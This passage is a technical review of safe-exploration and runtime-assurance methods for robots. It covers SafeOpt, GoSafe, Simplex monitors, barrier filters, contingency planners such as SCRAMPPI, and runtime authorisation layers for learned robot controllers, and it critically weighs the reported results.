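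A maximum measurement error is also hard to justify if the errors are heavy-tailed. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) draws many errors from a model of the noise and uses the largest as the limit. In a simulated example with heavy-tailed noise, this method stayed safe while the standard one tried an unsafe setting. However, the scale of the noise was a fifth of the setting's value, while the standard method assumed a scale of 0.00001, so the example doesn't show how much of the difference came from the heavy tail. Any error in the noise model also affects the new method's limit.

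*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) instead adjusts the margin after each trial, based on whether the trial was safe, to keep the violation rate near a chosen level. This suits problems where an occasional violation is tolerable, but because the method learns from violations, it is of little use if the first one destroys the robot.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explores with a learned model of the robot's motion, sampling several versions that fit the data and requiring each policy to be safe in all of them. The paper reports safe learning in simulation and on real robots, but the method depends on the sampled versions covering how the robot really moves.

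### Safe actions beyond unsafe ones

SafeOpt can't reach a safe action if unsafe ones separate it from the starting point. Every setting within a distance of (ℓ(x) − h)/L from x is safe, so a step of that length can't jump over an unsafe setting. Suppose the setting is the sideways position at which the robot passes a stack of boxes. If SafeOpt starts with the left-hand route, it can move the robot's path right only until the robot almost touches the boxes. It will never try the gap on the other side, however many trials it runs.

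This matters for rare safe actions because near misses often surround them. A second starting point would help, but only if a safe action in the other region is already known. Even recent versions, such as the one in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), assume at least one safe setting to start from.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) first learns the states from which a backup controller can recover. It then tries settings far from the known safe ones, and the backup takes over if the robot approaches the edge of the recoverable states.

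The method was tested on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns an arm to keep a pole upright. After 20 ordinary SafeOpt trials and 100 more to learn the recoverable states, it searched more widely. The backup cut most of those trials short, but one search found a second safe region with a slightly better setting, and the pole never fell. A method that only discouraged failures found similar settings in 28 trials with 10 failures and in 18 trials with 7 failures.

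GoSafe can find an isolated safe action only if the whole movement stays in states from which the backup can recover. The robot could use GoSafe to approach the right-hand gap and back out, but not to test a manoeuvre it can't interrupt. Baumann and colleagues set β to 3 instead of calculating it, so the formal guarantee didn't cover their test.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Runtime assurance applies the same idea to everyday operation. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller, such as a planner, runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. The monitor switches to a simple, well-tested controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, however complicated the planner is.

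For a robot whose simple controller just brakes, the monitor needs a stopping distance. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the formula

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, τ the reaction delay, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. In Or's example, a robot travels at 1.2 metres per second with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres. It needs 0.95 metres. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres that the robot can reliably see to be clear, the monitor should intervene. Slowing to 1 metre per second would be enough.

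The calculation depends on an accurate value of a. If oil on the floor reduces braking to 0.4 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.3 metres to stop, and a monitor that uses the value for dry concrete will hand over far too late.

A safety filter usually changes the planner's command slightly instead of replacing the controller. Barrier functions, which some planners use inside the sampler, can also check the final command. For example, a simple rule limits the robot's speed towards a shelf to h per second, where h is its distance from the shelf. The robot can then approach at up to 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, but only 0.2 metres per second from 20 cm away. The filter needs a model of how each command will change the distance.

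*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) tested a safety layer on a set of tanks whose water levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. The layer kept every level in this range for about 2,000 seconds of exploration, whereas one level fell to 44.8% without it. Because that violation was small, the test is only weak evidence of how the layer would handle severe disturbances.

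### Keeping an escape open

Stopping isn't always a sufficient fallback. A drone that has lost a motor needs somewhere to land, and a car on ice may need to reach the roadside. *Contingency Constrained Planning with MPPI within MPPI* (Jung, Estornell and Everett, 2024) therefore requires an escape from every state along a plan. Its planner, Contingency-MPPI, uses a second sampling search from each of those states to find a route to a safe area within a time limit. If any search fails, the planner gives the plan an infinite cost.

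The second search, which looks for an escape from each state in the plan, can also miss a rare safe action. Suppose a plan has 30 states, and the planner draws 100 independent samples at each. If 5% of samples reach safety, it finds an escape from all 30 states 84% of the time. If only 1% do, it almost never finds all 30 escapes, so it rejects a good plan. Jung and colleagues make escapes easier to find by refining the samples over several rounds. Any escape the search finds is valid if the model is right, so missed escapes mainly reduce performance.

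*SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) replaces the second search with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the safe area to calculate which states can reach it in time. The planner can then look up each state instead of searching from it. In one simulated test, a robot crossed 100 cluttered maps that it discovered as it went. In the other, a car took a bend with hidden ice patches on 25 roads. The comparison also included contingency MPC (CMPC), which plans a normal route and an escape that share the same first action.

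| Planner | Reached the goal on cluttered maps | Completed the icy bend | Completed the bend after starting an escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI, no escape required | 88% | 12% | 3 of 25 |
| CMPC | 84% | 72% | 8 of 12 |
| Contingency-MPPI | 97% | 80% | 20 of 24 |
| SCRAMPPI | 100% | 100% | 23 of 23 |

Keeping an escape available didn't stop the robot from doing its task, but the robot took longer. On the maps, successful runs averaged 16.0 seconds with MPPI and 20.4 with SCRAMPPI. Planning took about 50 milliseconds per round with SCRAMPPI and 165 with Contingency-MPPI.

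The simulations included no random disturbances. On the ice, SCRAMPPI calculated its escapes as if the whole road were icy. The paper describes this pessimistic assumption only for SCRAMPPI, so it may account for some of SCRAMPPI's lead. Srirangam and colleagues report that SCRAMPPI never entered a state without an escape, but they judged this with the same calculation the planner used.

A real wheeled robot running SCRAMPPI reached its goal in all 20 ordinary trials. In 20 other trials, an operator signalled an emergency, and the robot reached a hiding place within 1.6 seconds every time. Because there were only 20 emergency trials, the escape's failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

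Even an imperfect escape can change the decision at the half-blocked aisle. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of its plan and, if the plan fails, the escape fails at most 14% of the time. The expected harm is then at most 10% × 14% × 100 = 1.4 from failed escapes, plus about 0.4 from successful ones, which end with the robot having to stop. The total is well below the fallback's harm of 5, so the robot can try the plan. But the real trials started each escape from normal driving. After a failed swerve, the robot may already be skidding, and the oil that made it skid will also affect the escape.

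Each method needs some knowledge of the real system that a trial can't safely provide.

| Method | What it must know | What can happen if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt and LoSBO | A safe starting point, and how quickly safety can change between settings | A trial goes too far |
| Simplex monitor | The states from which the simple controller can recover | The handover comes too late |
| Barrier filter | How commands affect the distance to danger | An unsafe command passes |
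| Reachability | The equations of motion and the largest possible disturbance | A state seems to have an escape but doesn't |
| Contingency-MPPI | A model of the robot's motion and the location of safe areas | The planned escape fails |

Reachability is also limited to systems with few variables, because the calculation covers a grid of all possible states. Srirangam and colleagues' robot on the maps had three variables, and its grid of 640,000 cells took about 0.06 seconds to calculate. Their car had five variables, and its grid of about 21 million cells took 9.7 seconds.

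### Trying an action in stages

A robot can easily try driving through a narrow gap in stages. It can move at 0.1 metres per second, measure its clearance every few centimetres and reverse if the gap is tighter than expected. The gap is the same width at any speed, so a slow trial is good evidence about whether the robot fits.

A slow trial of a swerve is much weaker evidence, because sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed. It equals v²/r, where v is the speed and r is the turn's radius. With a radius of 2 metres, the acceleration is 0.5 m/s² at 1 m/s, 2 m/s² at 2 m/s and 4.5 m/s² at the full speed of 3 m/s. If the tyres can hold 4 m/s², both slower trials succeed but the robot slides at full speed. Trials that record only whether the robot slid give no warning of this. If the engineer also measures the available grip, the formula gives a speed limit of about 2.8 m/s.

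Conditions can matter as much as speed. The bend in Srirangam and colleagues' simulation can be taken at about 6.5 metres per second on snow but only 4.6 on ice. A car that had passed every trial on snow at 5 metres per second would slide off on ice at the same speed.

Other actions don't work if they are slowed down. A robot can't jump across a ditch at a tenth of the speed, and a slow swerve won't avoid a falling box. Going slowly can also add danger, as when a robot crosses a lane of moving forklifts. Some actions can be split into steps but include one that can't be undone, such as letting go of a load. In software, a database can often undo a trial change before making it permanent, but a sent email can't be taken back.

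*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adds a state to its safe set only if the robot can get there safely and return. This rule protects the robot from dead ends, but it also excludes safe one-way actions, such as driving down a step that the robot can't climb back up.

By the 3/n rule, each stage needs about 60 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 5%, so four stages need about 240. Because this takes so many trials, it is useful to compare measurements with predictions at each stage. If the model predicts a clearance of 4 cm and the robot measures 2.5 cm, the engineer has found an error before anything hits a shelf.

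### Authorising an action at run time

Robot systems increasingly use a large trained model to turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movement. The model may assign high confidence to an action even when its estimate of the surroundings is wrong. A review by Or, who founded a company called STATE16, covers research on how such systems could authorise each action before carrying it out.

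Or describes an authorisation layer between the model and the motors. It checks whether the action fits the instruction, whether the robot's picture of its surroundings is reliable, and whether the movement is physically possible, permitted in that place and safe over the next few seconds. It also needs a fallback and a record that lets people reconstruct the decision later. The layer can approve the action, change it, block it, switch to the fallback or request human input.

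In one of Or's examples, a warehouse robot is told to move to a pallet and proposes a shortcut based on an outdated map. A check of the instruction finds nothing harmful, and the motor controller accepts the command because the map shows free space. Only a check on the map would stop the robot. When a system approves an action that is unsafe or lacks enough evidence, Or calls it a silent failure. By this definition, authorising an action can be a failure even if the action happens to succeed.

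When the surroundings are uncertain, Or suggests approving an action only if it is safe in every state the robot could plausibly be in. As the uncertainty grows, this rule rejects more actions, including safe ones. Requiring an action to pass several checks has a similar drawback. If each of seven checks independently rejects 5% of safe actions, together they reject about 30%. Even then, the checks may all miss the same danger if they rely on the same map.

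Or's review concludes that none of the research areas it covers provides a complete authorisation layer. It proposes judging these layers by the quality of their interventions as well as by how often the robot completes its task. One measure of intervention quality is the number of safe actions refused, which Mootz and colleagues count.

Asking a person also takes time, so the robot needs somewhere safe to wait. At the half-blocked aisle, it can stand still while someone looks at the gap. A drone with a nearly empty battery can't wait for long, so it has to ask while it still has enough charge to land.
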